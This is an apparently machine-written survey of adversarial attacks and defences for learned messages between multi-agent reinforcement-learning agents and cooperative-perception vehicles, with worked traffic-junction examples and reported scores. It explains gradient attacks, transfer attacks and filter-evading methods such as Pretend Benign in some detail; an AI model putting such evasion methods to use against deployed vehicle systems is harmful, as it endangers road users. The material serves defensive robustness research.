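# Adversarial training and smoothness regularization for communication between learning agents

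## How learning agents use messages and how messages are attacked

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In many systems, the agents also learn to send each other messages. A learned message is usually a short vector of numbers whose meaning depends entirely on the networks that produce and read it, so a small change to the numbers can make the receiving agent act badly even when its own observations are accurate.

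Adversarial training and smoothness regularization are two ways to make agents resistant to attacks before they are deployed. Adversarial training exposes the agents to messages that an attacker has altered to do as much damage as possible. Smoothness regularization adds a penalty to the training objective that grows when a small change in a message produces a large change in an agent's response. Related methods keep the messages far apart from one another or limit how much a message can change a decision. Researchers ran many of the main experiments between 2021 and 2024 in simulation, using grid worlds, road junctions and small battles in the video game StarCraft II.

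### Partial views and a shared reward

The usual mathematical setting is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In the definition from Amato's (2024) *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the environment has a state $s$ that no agent observes directly. At each step, every agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ simultaneously, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on $s$ and the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. Each agent gets its own observation $o_i$, and the team gets a single reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$. The shared reward makes the problem cooperative.

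One observation rarely reveals the state, so an agent keeps a history $\tau_i$ of what it has seen and done. Its policy $\pi_i$ is a rule that maps this history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The value of the team's policies is the reward they can expect to collect over time:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$ here, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 10 five steps ahead counts as 5.9 now. Many agents estimate an action value $Q_i(\tau_i, a)$, the return they expect after taking action $a$, and take the action with the highest estimate.

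Training usually happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and even the true state. After deployment, each agent can use only its own history. Amato describes this arrangement, called centralized training for decentralized execution, as the most common in the field.

The Dec-POMDP with communication (Dec-POMDP-Com) relaxes this restriction by adding a set of messages $\mathcal{M}$ to the model, so that a policy can depend on what the other agents send as well as on $\tau_i$. Amato points out that if messages were instantaneous, free and noiseless, agents would do best to send their observations. Observations are typically too much to transmit and process, so researchers let agents learn shorter messages. When an attacker interferes with these messages, they are no longer noiseless.

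### One message from encoder to action

Traffic Junction, a common test, is about the simplest case. In the version used in *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026), cars follow crossing routes, see only a short distance, and can either stop or go. Each collision costs the team 10 points of reward, and every step that a car spends on the road costs 0.01. One collision therefore lowers the reward as much as a thousand car-steps of waiting. Ignoring discounting, a car that knows nothing about the crossing road should wait a step whenever doing so has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting a crash, so a message from a car on that road is very useful.

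Suppose car B is approaching a blind corner and car A is waiting on the other side of it. B's message encoder, the part of the network that turns observations into a message, produces the vector $m_B = (0.6, -0.2)$. The channel carries it to A. If several cars are sending, an aggregation step combines their messages into one vector, often by averaging them or by weighting some more than others. A's receiver then puts the result together with A's own observations and scores the two actions. Let this invented receiver compute the margin of stop over go as

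$$Q(\text{stop}) - Q(\text{go}) = 2m_1 - m_2 - 1,$$

where the $-1$ comes from A's own view of an empty road. The message gives $1.2 + 0.2 - 1 = 0.4$. The margin is positive, so A stops.

Published systems differ mostly in how they divide up this path. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) represents the encoder as $m_i = F(x_i)$ and everything on the receiving side as $Z_j = G(m_1, \dots, m_N)$. Its agents are simulated drones and self-driving vehicles, and the output $Z_j$ is a set of detected objects rather than a driving decision. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent one policy for sending and another for acting, with a communication protocol between them that aggregates the messages. Some systems repeat the process several times before any agent acts. In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026),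 each round encodes the agents' hidden states, selects which agents are connected to which, aggregates the messages and updates the hidden states. An altered message in round one then changes what its receiver sends in round two, so the damage can reach agents whose channels the attacker never touched.

In DIAL, an influential method from 2016, the training signal passes backwards from the receiver through the message into the sender's encoder. The sender and receiver develop their own meaning for a value such as 0.6, based on what earns reward. The receiver trains only on messages from its teammates' encoders, so ordinary training doesn't control how it responds to a vector that no encoder would produce. An attacker can use the same derivative that improves the encoder's messages to work out how to corrupt them.

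### Three threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, on how many channels and with what knowledge. A norm measures the size of the change $\delta = m' - m$ between the original message $m$ and the altered message $m'$. The infinity norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number, and the 2-norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two messages. If an attacker moves every number in a 100-number message by 0.1, the infinity norm is 0.1 and the 2-norm is 1, so a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ means little unless the norm is given.

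The bounded-change model requires the change $\delta$ to a message to satisfy $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where $p$ specifies the norm. Tu and colleagues use it with the infinity norm for messages from one or more malicious agents. They argue that small changes may be the most dangerous, because a corrupted message that looks normal is hard to detect. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification*, Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) let the attacker change every incoming message within the bound, arguing that any channel can suffer interference in practice.

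In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) argue that attack models limited to small-norm changes miss most realistic attacks, because swapping one word in a sentence or shifting a signal by a few bits can put the altered message a large distance from the original. Their model instead lets the attacker replace up to $C$ of the $N-1$ messages an agent receives with anything, where $C < (N-1)/2$. They reason that an attacker will rarely control most channels because taking over each one takes effort. Their defence, the ablated message ensemble (AME), makes a decision from each of many small subsets of the messages and then takes the majority or median decision.

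The random-alteration model comes from *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). The attacker can alter each message with probability $p$, and can change it by any amount. An agent may be able to spot such changes. For example, if a message places the target at (1, 1) and the agent has already searched there, the message is probably false.

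None of these models contains the others at the settings people actually use. At a junction with four cars, car A receives (0.6, −0.2) from B, (0.5, −0.1) from C and (0.7, −0.3) from D. Their average is (0.6, −0.2), so the receiver above has the same margin of 0.4 and A stops. Let $\varepsilon = 0.2$ in the infinity norm, $C = 1$ and $p = 0.3$, with independent draws. Three altered versions of what A receives each turn the margin negative and send A into the junction.

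| Messages A receives from B, C and D | Every message within ε = 0.2 | One message replaced (C = 1) | Each message altered with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.0), (0.3, 0.1), (0.5, −0.1) | allowed | forbidden: three messages differ | needs all three draws: 2.7% of steps |
| (−1, 1), (0.5, −0.1), (0.7, −0.3) | forbidden: B's message moves by 1.6 | allowed at every step | needs B alone: 14.7% of steps |
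| (−1, 1), (−1, 1), (0.7, −0.3) | forbidden | forbidden: two messages differ | needs B and C alone: 6.3% of steps |

These attacks call for different defences. If A takes the median of each number instead of the average, it withstands the attack in the second row with a margin of 0.1. It still drives into the junction under the attack in the first row, because shifting all three messages slightly shifts their median by the same amount. A receiver that keeps the average but starts with a margin of 0.7 withstands the first attack, which reduces the margin by 0.6, but not the second, which reduces it by about 1.47. Under the random-alteration model, a defence cannot rely on a limit of $C = 1$. Two or more of A's three messages change in 21.6% of steps, so the chance that the limit holds throughout a 20-step episode is under 1%.

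The models overlap at extreme settings. If messages lie between −1 and 1, a budget of $\varepsilon = 2$ on every channel allows any change to the messages, and so does $p = 1$. The messages then carry no trustworthy information, and Yuan and colleagues set that case aside as trivial. With only two cars, A receives a single message, so $C$ has to be zero and the replacement model can't describe an attack at the junction this example began with.

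### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full access to the victim's network, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker lacks this access. Xue and colleagues consider white-box access too idealistic for many real settings, so they train an attacker that earns reward when the team loses reward. Standen and colleagues assume white-box access because they want to find the worst-case weakness.

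An attacker without the victim's weights can query the victim many times, which Tu and colleagues consider too slow to do in real time, or train a surrogate network and hope that whatever fools the surrogate also fools the victim. In their experiments, the plain version of this transfer attack failed almost completely on learned messages. Two networks trained for the same task can use quite different internal vectors, and even reordering the numbers in a vector breaks the match. The attack became much more effective when they assumed that the attacker could eavesdrop on real messages and trained the surrogate to produce similar ones. Keeping a learned code private therefore gives some protection, though probably not much on a channel that an outsider can listen to. Results on attacks that alter observations rather than messages suggest the same. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative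 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attack that needs less information than imitating the victims matched or beat the imitation-based attacks on several tasks.

### Gradient attacks in one step and in many

Most white-box attacks on messages start from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced for images. Let $L$ be a loss that rises as the receiver's decision gets worse from the team's point of view. The attacker computes how $L$ changes with each number in the message, keeps only the signs, and moves every number by the full budget:

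$$m' = m + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_m L(m)\big)$$

For car A, a worse decision means a smaller margin of stop over go, so the attacker lowers $m_1$ and raises $m_2$. The sizes of the two weights add up to 3, so the margin falls by $3\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the message becomes (0.5, −0.1), the margin is 0.1 and A still stops. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it becomes (0.4, 0.0), the margin is −0.2 and A goes. With 100 numbers, each with a weight of only 0.1, the margin would fall by $10\varepsilon$, although no single number matters much. The 2014 paper's explanation for the success of such attacks is essentially that networks behave too linearly, so many small changes add up.

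Averaging weakens the attacker's influence. If only B's message moves by 0.2 and C and D report honestly, A's margin drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and the car stays where it is. Tu and colleagues saw the same effect in their detection systems, where a single attacker became less effective as the number of honest agents rose.

Real receivers are not linear, and one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the message back whenever it leaves the allowed region. For an infinity-norm budget that last operation is just clipping:

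$$m^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[m-\varepsilon,\; m+\varepsilon]}\Big(m^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(m^{(k)})\big)\Big), \qquad m^{(0)} = m$$

In a simple example, a receiver's margin starts at 0.2 and falls by as much as the attacker raises the first number in a message. Raising the second number lowers the margin at the same rate for the first 0.06, then increases it three times as fast. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, FGSM raises both numbers by 0.2 and leaves the margin at 0.36, higher than before the attack. Five PGD steps of 0.05 raise the first number to its limit, while the change in the second moves back and forth across 0.06 and ends at 0.05. This brings the margin to −0.05 and flips the decision. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that small clipped steps gave better results than one large step on images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant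 to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put the search for a worst-case input inside the training loop, which is the core of adversarial training.

The names FGSM and PGD do not fix a budget, which makes comparing papers confusing. Tu and colleagues clip their PGD changes to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. Yu and colleagues take five steps of 0.3 with no projection in their formula, so PGD can move a number in a message by 1.5, while their FGSM can move it by 1. In the newest scores, from *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026), CroMAC, the defence of Yuan and colleagues, scored 64.5 on one StarCraft map with no attack, 0.3 under FGSM at scale 0.3, and 31.4 under five-step PGD at the same scale. PGD, supposedly the stronger attack, did far less harm, probably because the budgets differed. Song and colleagues let FGSM move every number by 0.3 times the typical message amplitude,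 but hold PGD inside a 2-norm ball, apparently with a radius equal to that amplitude. In a message of 128 numbers, the FGSM change would have a 2-norm of about 3.4 amplitudes, which is outside that ball.

### Clean and attacked performance

Clean performance is how well the team does when nobody alters a message, measured by reward, success rate or number of collisions, depending on the task. Attacked performance is the same measure under a stated attack. The gap can be large. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that an undefended team of four succeeded in 95.8% of clean episodes and 2.5% of episodes under the strongest attack, although the attacker altered observations rather than messages. In the small Traffic Junction of Standen and colleagues, where cars share their raw observations, a PGD attack on about three quarters of the steps lowered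 the reward from −1.33 to −18.3 and raised collisions per episode from 0.01 to 1.64.

Performance under attack depends heavily on the attack's objective, so a good score may mean only that the attack was poor. Standen and colleagues ran PGD on the large junction with two different losses, using the same budget and attacking about half the steps. A loss that merely discouraged the victim's preferred action lowered the reward from −28.2 to −31.0, while one that steered the victim towards the action it rated worst lowered it to −227.7. The number of changed actions is also an unreliable measure of lost reward. In the small junction, one rule for timing the attack changed the victim's action on every attacked step but left the reward at −1.48, barely below its value without an attack. In a navigation task, some attacks raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2.04 because the team had not learned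 the best policy.

A measured score shows how a team performed against the attacks tested. A certificate is a proof that a stated property, such as the choice of action staying the same, holds for every attack within a stated threat model, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The proof covers only the system it analyzes. Ahmed's certified check of action stability, for example, applies to a smoothed version of the policy, not to the policy Ahmed deploys.

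## Adversarial training against small message changes

Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD during training and adjusts the weights to withstand the perturbations it finds. In the original image experiments, the attack alters the input image. With communicating agents, it alters the message after the encoder has produced it, so the sender's observation remains correct.

### The objective and one training step

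With $m_j = F(x_j)$ for agent $j$'s message and $G$ for the receiving side, as before, the objective that Tu and colleagues use is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(G(m_1,\dots,m_i+\delta,\dots,m_N),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $y$ is the correct output, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the designer's.

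In one training step, every agent encodes its observation and the algorithm picks an agent $i$ whose message it will alter. It freezes the weights and runs PGD on $\delta$. Then it adds $\delta$ to the message, computes the task loss against the correct output, and updates $\theta$ while treating $\delta$ as a constant. The algorithm computes a new $\delta$ for every sample. Fifteen PGD steps add fifteen forward and fifteen backward passes through the receiver, which account for most of the added training computation.

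Take car A at the blind corner again. Its margin of stop over go is $w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + b$, with weights $(2, -1)$ and $b = -1$, and car B's message is (0.6, −0.2). For a linear receiver like this one the inner problem has an exact answer. The worst change within the budget leaves a margin of

$$w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + b - \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2|)$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the worst-case margin is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$. Adversarial training optimizes this margin instead of the clean margin of 0.4. Increasing $w_1$ by 0.1 adds 0.06 to the clean margin but lets the attacker subtract another 0.02, so the worst-case margin rises by 0.04. Making $w_2$ more negative by 0.1 adds 0.02 and lets the attacker subtract another 0.02, so the worst-case margin doesn't change. Ordinary training would keep strengthening both weights. Adversarial training removes the incentive to rely on any number in the message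 whose magnitude is at most $\varepsilon$, because the attacker can change it to zero.

In the objective above, $\theta$ covers the whole model, so the update changes both the encoder and the receiver. Changing the encoder can also improve robustness. Suppose B's encoder doubles its message to (1.2, −0.4) and A's receiver halves its weights to $(1, -0.5)$. The clean margin is still 0.4, but an attack at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ now removes only 0.3, so A stops. If only the receiver trains, the messages keep the size and spacing that ordinary training gave them, and the receiver can only reweight them. Receiver-only training is practical, however, because it doesn't require changing the senders.

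Joint training can also make a team look more robust than it is. At a fixed $\varepsilon$, the team can reduce the effect of an attack by sending larger numbers, but an attacker who may also send larger numbers would do as much damage as before. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, avoid this problem by letting the attacker change each number in proportion to the size of the receiver's own features. They also describe a system, HEAL, in which a new type of vehicle joins by training its own encoder against a frozen receiver. An adversarially trained receiver in such a system would have to handle encoders that were not part of its training.

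### Drones and vehicles that share feature maps

Tu and colleagues ran the main test of this objective in 2021. The drones view four to eight objects on a table from two to seven viewpoints, in synthetic images with depth. The vehicles use a dataset built from real laser-scanner (LiDAR) logs, and a simulator generates the views of other vehicles in the scene. Each message is a feature map, a grid of numbers from a middle layer of the sender's network. The receiver merges the maps and outputs boxes around objects. The score is average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a true box, the shared region divided by the combined region, is above 0.7.

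Feature maps were mostly used in research at that time. Industry mainly shared finished detections, which need less bandwidth but give poorer accuracy, according to *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2023). Sharing detections doesn't prevent attacks, though. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) points out that an attacker can trivially insert or modify a bounding box.

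The attacker in the 2021 experiments may move every number in its feature map by up to 0.1. It doesn't simply maximize the training loss. For each object that the receiver would have detected, it minimizes

$$-\log(1 - p')\cdot \mathrm{IoU}(z', z)$$

where $z$ is the original box, $z'$ is the box after the attack and $p'$ is the confidence that the receiver still assigns to the object's original class. Lowering this quantity makes the object fade or its box drift. For regions that the receiver would have called background, the attacker pushes up the most likely object class to create a phantom. Detectors keep only the most confident box in each neighbourhood, so the loss concentrates on confident outputs. The design matters a good deal: with two vehicles, maximizing the plain training loss left an AP of 20.8, and this loss left 7.55.

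| Attacked AP, one attacker in the scene | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 0.37 | 4.45 | 13.77 |
| Vehicles, standard fusion | 7.55 | 52.31 | 76.18 |
| Vehicles, plain averaging | 0.90 | 12.93 | 41.77 |
| Vehicles, median fusion | 12.8 | 67.70 | 86.30 |

Vehicles with standard fusion scored between 82 and 93 without an attack. Random noise of the same size as the attack had no effect on detection, so the damage comes from the direction of the change.

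Extra honest senders dilute a false message, as at the junction, and also supply more views of the same objects. In the vehicle scores, when half the agents are cooperating attackers, AP rises from 7.55 with two agents to 28.31 with four and 35.13 with six. The attackers' share is the same each time, so the improvement presumably comes from the additional honest views.

Diluting a malicious message with honest ones depends on the receiver weighting messages about equally, and newer systems often don't. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines Where2comm, in which agents send only the regions that look most informative and the receiver weights them by attention and confidence. A malicious feature that scores well on both can get a large weight, so a small change to it can have a disproportionate effect on the merged map. Adding honest senders would offer much less protection in that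 design.

### Training against one attacker and meeting three

Adversarial training raised the two-vehicle system's AP under attack from 7.55 to 83.44. Tu and colleagues then trained four-vehicle systems against zero, one, two or three attackers and tested each system against each of these numbers of attackers. The attackers cooperate by optimizing their changes jointly, which makes the attack much stronger. Three cooperating attackers reduce an undefended system's AP to 12.07, compared with 24.27 when each attacker assumes that the other messages are honest.

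| Attackers in training | Tested with 0 | Tested with 1 | Tested with 2 | Tested with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.93 | 52.31 | 28.31 | 12.07 |
| 1 | 90.09 | 90.00 | 81.95 | 75.28 |
| 2 | 89.71 | 89.68 | 88.91 | 88.33 |
| 3 | 89.55 | 89.51 | 88.94 | 88.51 |

The last column is the hardest case, because three of the four vehicles are attackers and every message the victim receives is false. Training against three attackers still gives a score of 88.51. The victim apparently still uses its messages, since that score is higher than two undefended vehicles reach without an attack. Changing each number in a feature map by 0.1 evidently leaves most of the map's information intact, and the trained receiver can recover it.

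Training against a single attacker closes about 83% of the AP gap between 12.07 and 88.51. The remaining loss is still serious, since AP falls from 90.00 to 75.28 as the number of attackers in the test rises from one to three. Training against three attackers instead of two makes little difference, even when the test has three.

The general rule behind this table is simple. Let $S$ be the set of changes that training covers and $T$ the set that an attacker can use after deployment. If $T$ lies inside $S$, then for any fixed team and input

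$$\max_{\delta \in T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

so pushing down the right-hand side also limits the left. An attack by one vehicle is a special case of an attack by three in which two of the changes are zero. The system that trained against three attackers should therefore do at least as well against one, and it does (89.51 against 88.51). Nothing in the objective limits the loss outside $S$. A receiver that trained at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ may happen to resist $\varepsilon = 0.2$, or a single message replaced outright, but training gave it no reason to.

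Designers therefore have to guess the strongest attack in advance. They can't avoid this by making $S$ enormous, because if $S$ allows any change on every channel, the receiver learns to disregard its messages. Tu and colleagues suggest median fusion for cases where the threat model is unknown. It needs no attack during training and raises four vehicles' score under attack from 52.31 to 67.70, but adversarial training against the right threat model reaches 90.00.

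### Was the defence really almost perfect?

Tu and colleagues write that their trained models resist perturbations "almost perfectly". Their results support this for the attack they ran, but it is harder to tell whether a better attack within the same budget would have found a perturbation that worked.

The vehicle attack took one gradient step per frame, but the attacker reused the change from the previous frame, shifted to follow the vehicle's motion, so the steps accumulated over a drive. A one-step attack on four vehicles lowered AP to 52.31 with this reuse and only to 80.21 without it. The result doesn't depend on the one-step attack alone, because the drones faced fifteen steps and their attacked performance also matched their clean performance after training.

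But training and testing used the same white-box attack, with the same loss, norm and budget. The inequality above concerns the maximum over $S$, which PGD can miss because it follows local gradients. A network can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by shaping its loss surface so that PGD gets stuck. Testing with the same attack can't distinguish these two cases, but more steps, random starting points and a different attack loss would have helped.

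Experiments by Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of search can matter, although their receivers had no adversarial training and their budget was larger. They attacked V2VAM, a system in which all vehicles share one type of sensor and encoder, and counted a box as correct at an overlap of 0.5. Without an attack, AP was 95.7 out of 100. One well-scaled step lowered it to 41.7, fifty steps to 8.1, and a search with five restarts of a hundred steps each to 3.0. Fifty steps of a badly chosen size lowered it only to 63.0, so a test using that attack alone would have made V2VAM seem fairly robust.

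Gradient attacks can also fail for a more basic reason. In HEAL and two similar systems, vehicles with different sensors translate their feature maps into a common form. The gradient of the attack loss is zero on more than 99% of the attacker's message, because each location in the merged map depends only on the same location in the incoming maps, and the loss covers only the locations that hold true objects. PGD therefore changes only those few cells, and the system still detects the object from the neighbouring ones. Wang and colleagues trained a generator, a network that reads the current feature maps and outputs a full perturbation in one pass. It perturbs both the object and its surroundings. On HEAL, clean AP was 86.6. The badly scaled attack reduced it to 82.2, a smaller drop than random noise caused (74.4). The long search with restarts reduced it to 27.7, and the generator reduced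 it to 20.0.

Adversarial training inherits these weaknesses because its inner loop is one of these attacks. If the search never touches 99% of the message, the receiver is never trained on changes there. But on GenComm and UniTrans, two systems whose gradients cover the whole message, the long search did more damage than the generator at the same budget. It took 13 to 29 seconds per frame on an embedded vehicle computer, compared with 2 milliseconds for the generator. That is too slow for use on the road, but the search can still be used in training, though it slows training down.

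### An attack that training did not include

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, tested an adversarially trained receiver against an attack of a different kind. Six simulated vehicles at a junction average their feature maps, and one of the victim's five teammates is malicious. The researchers trained the detector against PGD with 15 steps and a budget of 0.5, then attacked it with the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) method, an optimization attack that uses another loss. These are the scores at an overlap of 0.5:

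| Receiver | Attack | AP |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | PGD | 44.2 |
| Trained against PGD | PGD | 75.6 |
| Trained against PGD | C&W | 43.2 |
| Ignores all messages | none possible | 64.1 |
| Filters out suspicious teammates | PGD | 77.9 |
| Filters out suspicious teammates | C&W | 74.5 |

Under the unfamiliar attack, the trained receiver did about 21 points worse than a vehicle that did not communicate. The filter in the last two rows is ROBOSAC, the defence Li and colleagues propose. It compares the victim's detections with and without messages from a random group of teammates, and uses their messages only if the two sets of detections roughly agree. It needs no knowledge of how the attacker computes its changes.

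This result is damaging but narrow, since it comes from one vehicle in one scene of 100 frames. The comparison has no C&W score for an undefended receiver, so it doesn't show how much protection remained. C&W usually penalizes the size of a change instead of capping it, so some of its messages may have fallen outside the region that training covered. In that case, $S$ was again too small. Otherwise, PGD training failed to find the worst changes within its own budget, which would be a more serious criticism of the method.

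Later papers in this field mostly discuss adversarial training only briefly. *Collaborative Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, calls it effective if the attack model is known. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, dismiss it for limited generalization and heavy computation. Their own defence checks for sudden changes between frames. Detections in consecutive frames have a similarity of around 0.8 in normal driving and rarely above 0.3 under attack, so the receiver can test groups of senders against the previous frame and drop the likely attackers. This restores between 79.4% and 86.9% of the precision before the attack. The receiver trained against three attackers in 2021 kept about 98% of the undefended system's score without an attack, but it had trained on the kind of attack it faced.

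The criticism that adversarial training has limited generalization seems fair on the available evidence, but that evidence is thin. None of these studies trained a receiver against several attack methods at once, or against a generator, and then tested it on a new attack.

### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

The attacks so far are mostly white-box. Transfer attacks, which rely on a surrogate network, did much less damage in the 2021 experiments. With two agents, the version without eavesdropping left AP at 81.31 for the vehicles and 66.21 for the drones, almost exactly their clean scores. For the version that eavesdrops on real messages, Tu and colleagues trained a discriminator to distinguish those messages from the surrogate's, and trained the surrogate's encoder to make the two harder to distinguish. This lowered AP to 72.45 for the vehicles and 42.59 for the drones,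 still far above the white-box scores of 7.55 and 0.37.

These attacks have since improved. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that optimizes one message change against five surrogate detectors, then sends it to a sixth without querying it. Average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.3 fell by 18 to 38 points across five victims. A faster version produces each change in 40 to 56 milliseconds. The six detectors combine two feature extractors with three fusion methods, so every victim shares its type of extractor with two of the surrogates. The attack would probably do less well against a detector whose design was unlike any of the surrogates.

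Wang and colleagues found that how well an attack transfers between systems depends on how similar their message spaces are. A generator trained on STAMP, another of the translating systems, cut HEAL's AP to 20.4, about the same as HEAL's own generator did. No generator transferred to CodeFilling, which converts each message into entries from a private codebook. Its AP stayed near 85, against 87.6 with no attack. UniTrans, which translates messages with a transformer, fell only to between 56.4 and 80.0, compared with 12.8 under its own generator. These results fit the 2021 explanation that attacks fail to transfer when internal vectors do not match. Shared standards for feature maps would make vehicles from different makers compatible, but would also make attacks transfer between them.

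If training makes a receiver robust to all white-box attacks within a given budget, the receiver is also robust to all transferred attacks within that budget. Transferred attacks are useful for checking adversarial training because they don't rely on the receiver's gradients. If a trained receiver resists PGD but fails against a message change computed using another model, its training has probably distorted the gradients instead of removing the weakness.

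### The 2026 attacks against filters

Most recent work on shared perception tries to reject or down-weight bad senders, and the newest attacks are designed to evade these filters. Pretend Benign, the attack used in the transfer experiments of Lin and colleagues, alters a message only where the receiver sees little and so cannot easily check it against its own view. On one detector, the ROBOSAC filter accepted the attacker in 20.8% of cases under the 2021 attack and in 99.7% under Pretend Benign. A stricter filter that compares feature maps always rejected the attacker under the 2021 attack and always accepted it under Pretend Benign. Without filtering, the 2021 attack was more harmful on that detector, reducing average precision at an overlap of 0.7 to 9, compared with 52 under Pretend Benign.

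The underlying difficulty is that vehicles communicate to learn about things they can't see. When Wang and colleagues ran their generator against the ROBOSAC filter on HEAL, the filter cut the share of detected objects that the attack erased from 75.6% to 26.2%. But the attack still erased 85.5% of the objects visible only to other vehicles.

Adversarial training instead keeps the altered message and trains the receiver to read it correctly. Whether this can work where the receiver has no view of its own is an open question. If a small change leaves some trace of a hidden pedestrian in the feature map, a trained receiver might learn to detect it. The receiver would then risk detecting pedestrians who aren't there, since the same attacker can also plant faint traces. The 2021 scores with three attackers are encouraging on this point, but that attack didn't specifically target hidden regions.

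The experiments by Lin, Wang, He and their respective colleagues don't settle the matter, because they all test filters and trust weights instead of adversarially trained receivers. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Poibrenski and colleagues that combines adversarial training with a consensus check. There is a good case for such combinations, since filters can reject many honest messages. The strongest filter in the study by Lin and colleagues, which tracks each sender's consistency over time, rejected every attacker in a test with imperfect communication. But it accepted only 72.55% of honest messages under ideal conditions, and only 4.4% when the vehicles' reported positions were off by about 20 centimetres.

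## Training against attackers that learn

The adversarial training described so far looks for the message change that most harms a single output. That suits a detector, which researchers score frame by frame. For agents that act, each decision affects the situations they face later, so a change that does little harm now can lead to much greater harm a few steps later.

### Attacks that plan ahead

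Suppose car A has two junctions to cross. At the first, a false message can make A wait for five steps, which reduces the team's reward by 0.05. If the attacker leaves A alone there, A reaches the second junction at the same time as car C, and a message change within the same budget sends A into C's path, which reduces the reward by 10. An attacker that looks for the most harmful change to each decision separately delays A at the first junction, which lets C get clear and loses the chance of a collision. The attacker can't detect this mistake from A's action values, because they estimate the return if nobody interferes later, and on that assumption waiting at the first junction is the worse action for the team.

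Reinforcement learning can train an attacker to plan ahead. The attacker's policy $\nu$ maps what it observes to a change in the message, and its reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed:

$$m'_t = m_t + \nu(o_t), \qquad \hat{R}_t = -R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

Maximizing the discounted sum of $\hat{R}_t$ is the same as minimizing the team's value $V^{\pi}$. While the team's policies stay fixed, they are part of the attacker's environment, so a standard algorithm can train the attacker. This requires observations and rewards but no gradients through the receiver.

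Xue and colleagues trained such an attacker inside one malicious agent, which otherwise acts and communicates as before. The attacker's input is the agent's history, the messages the agent has received and the message it was about to send. A penalty that grows with the squared distance between the original and altered messages replaces a fixed budget. In a predator-prey game with three agents, the untrained attacker's changes were essentially random and had no obvious effect. After training, they lowered the team's return by 40% in one version of the game and 33% in another.

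### Alternating training and how it fails

A team can train against a learned attacker by taking turns with it. The algorithm freezes the team and trains the attacker for a while, then freezes the attacker and trains the team under its attacks, and repeats. The aim is the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\; V^{\pi,\nu}$$

When the team and the attacker take turns learning, each faces an ordinary learning problem while the other is held fixed. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for attacks on observations and actions, showing that a team facing a fixed attacker has the same value as a team in an unattacked Dec-POMDP with suitably altered dynamics. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker that keeps learning, and training the two in turn may never converge.

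For example, suppose cars B and C both see the crossing road, A listens to one of them at a time, and the attacker can corrupt one car's messages. If A listens to B, the attacker learns to corrupt B, the team learns to listen to C, the attacker switches to C, and the team goes back to B. Each change helps one side against the other's current strategy, but repeating the cycle doesn't make the team more robust. Xue and colleagues observed half of such a cycle. They trained a defence that restored most of the team's return. When they froze the defence and trained the attacker again, the return fell by around 30% and 20% in the two versions of predator-prey.

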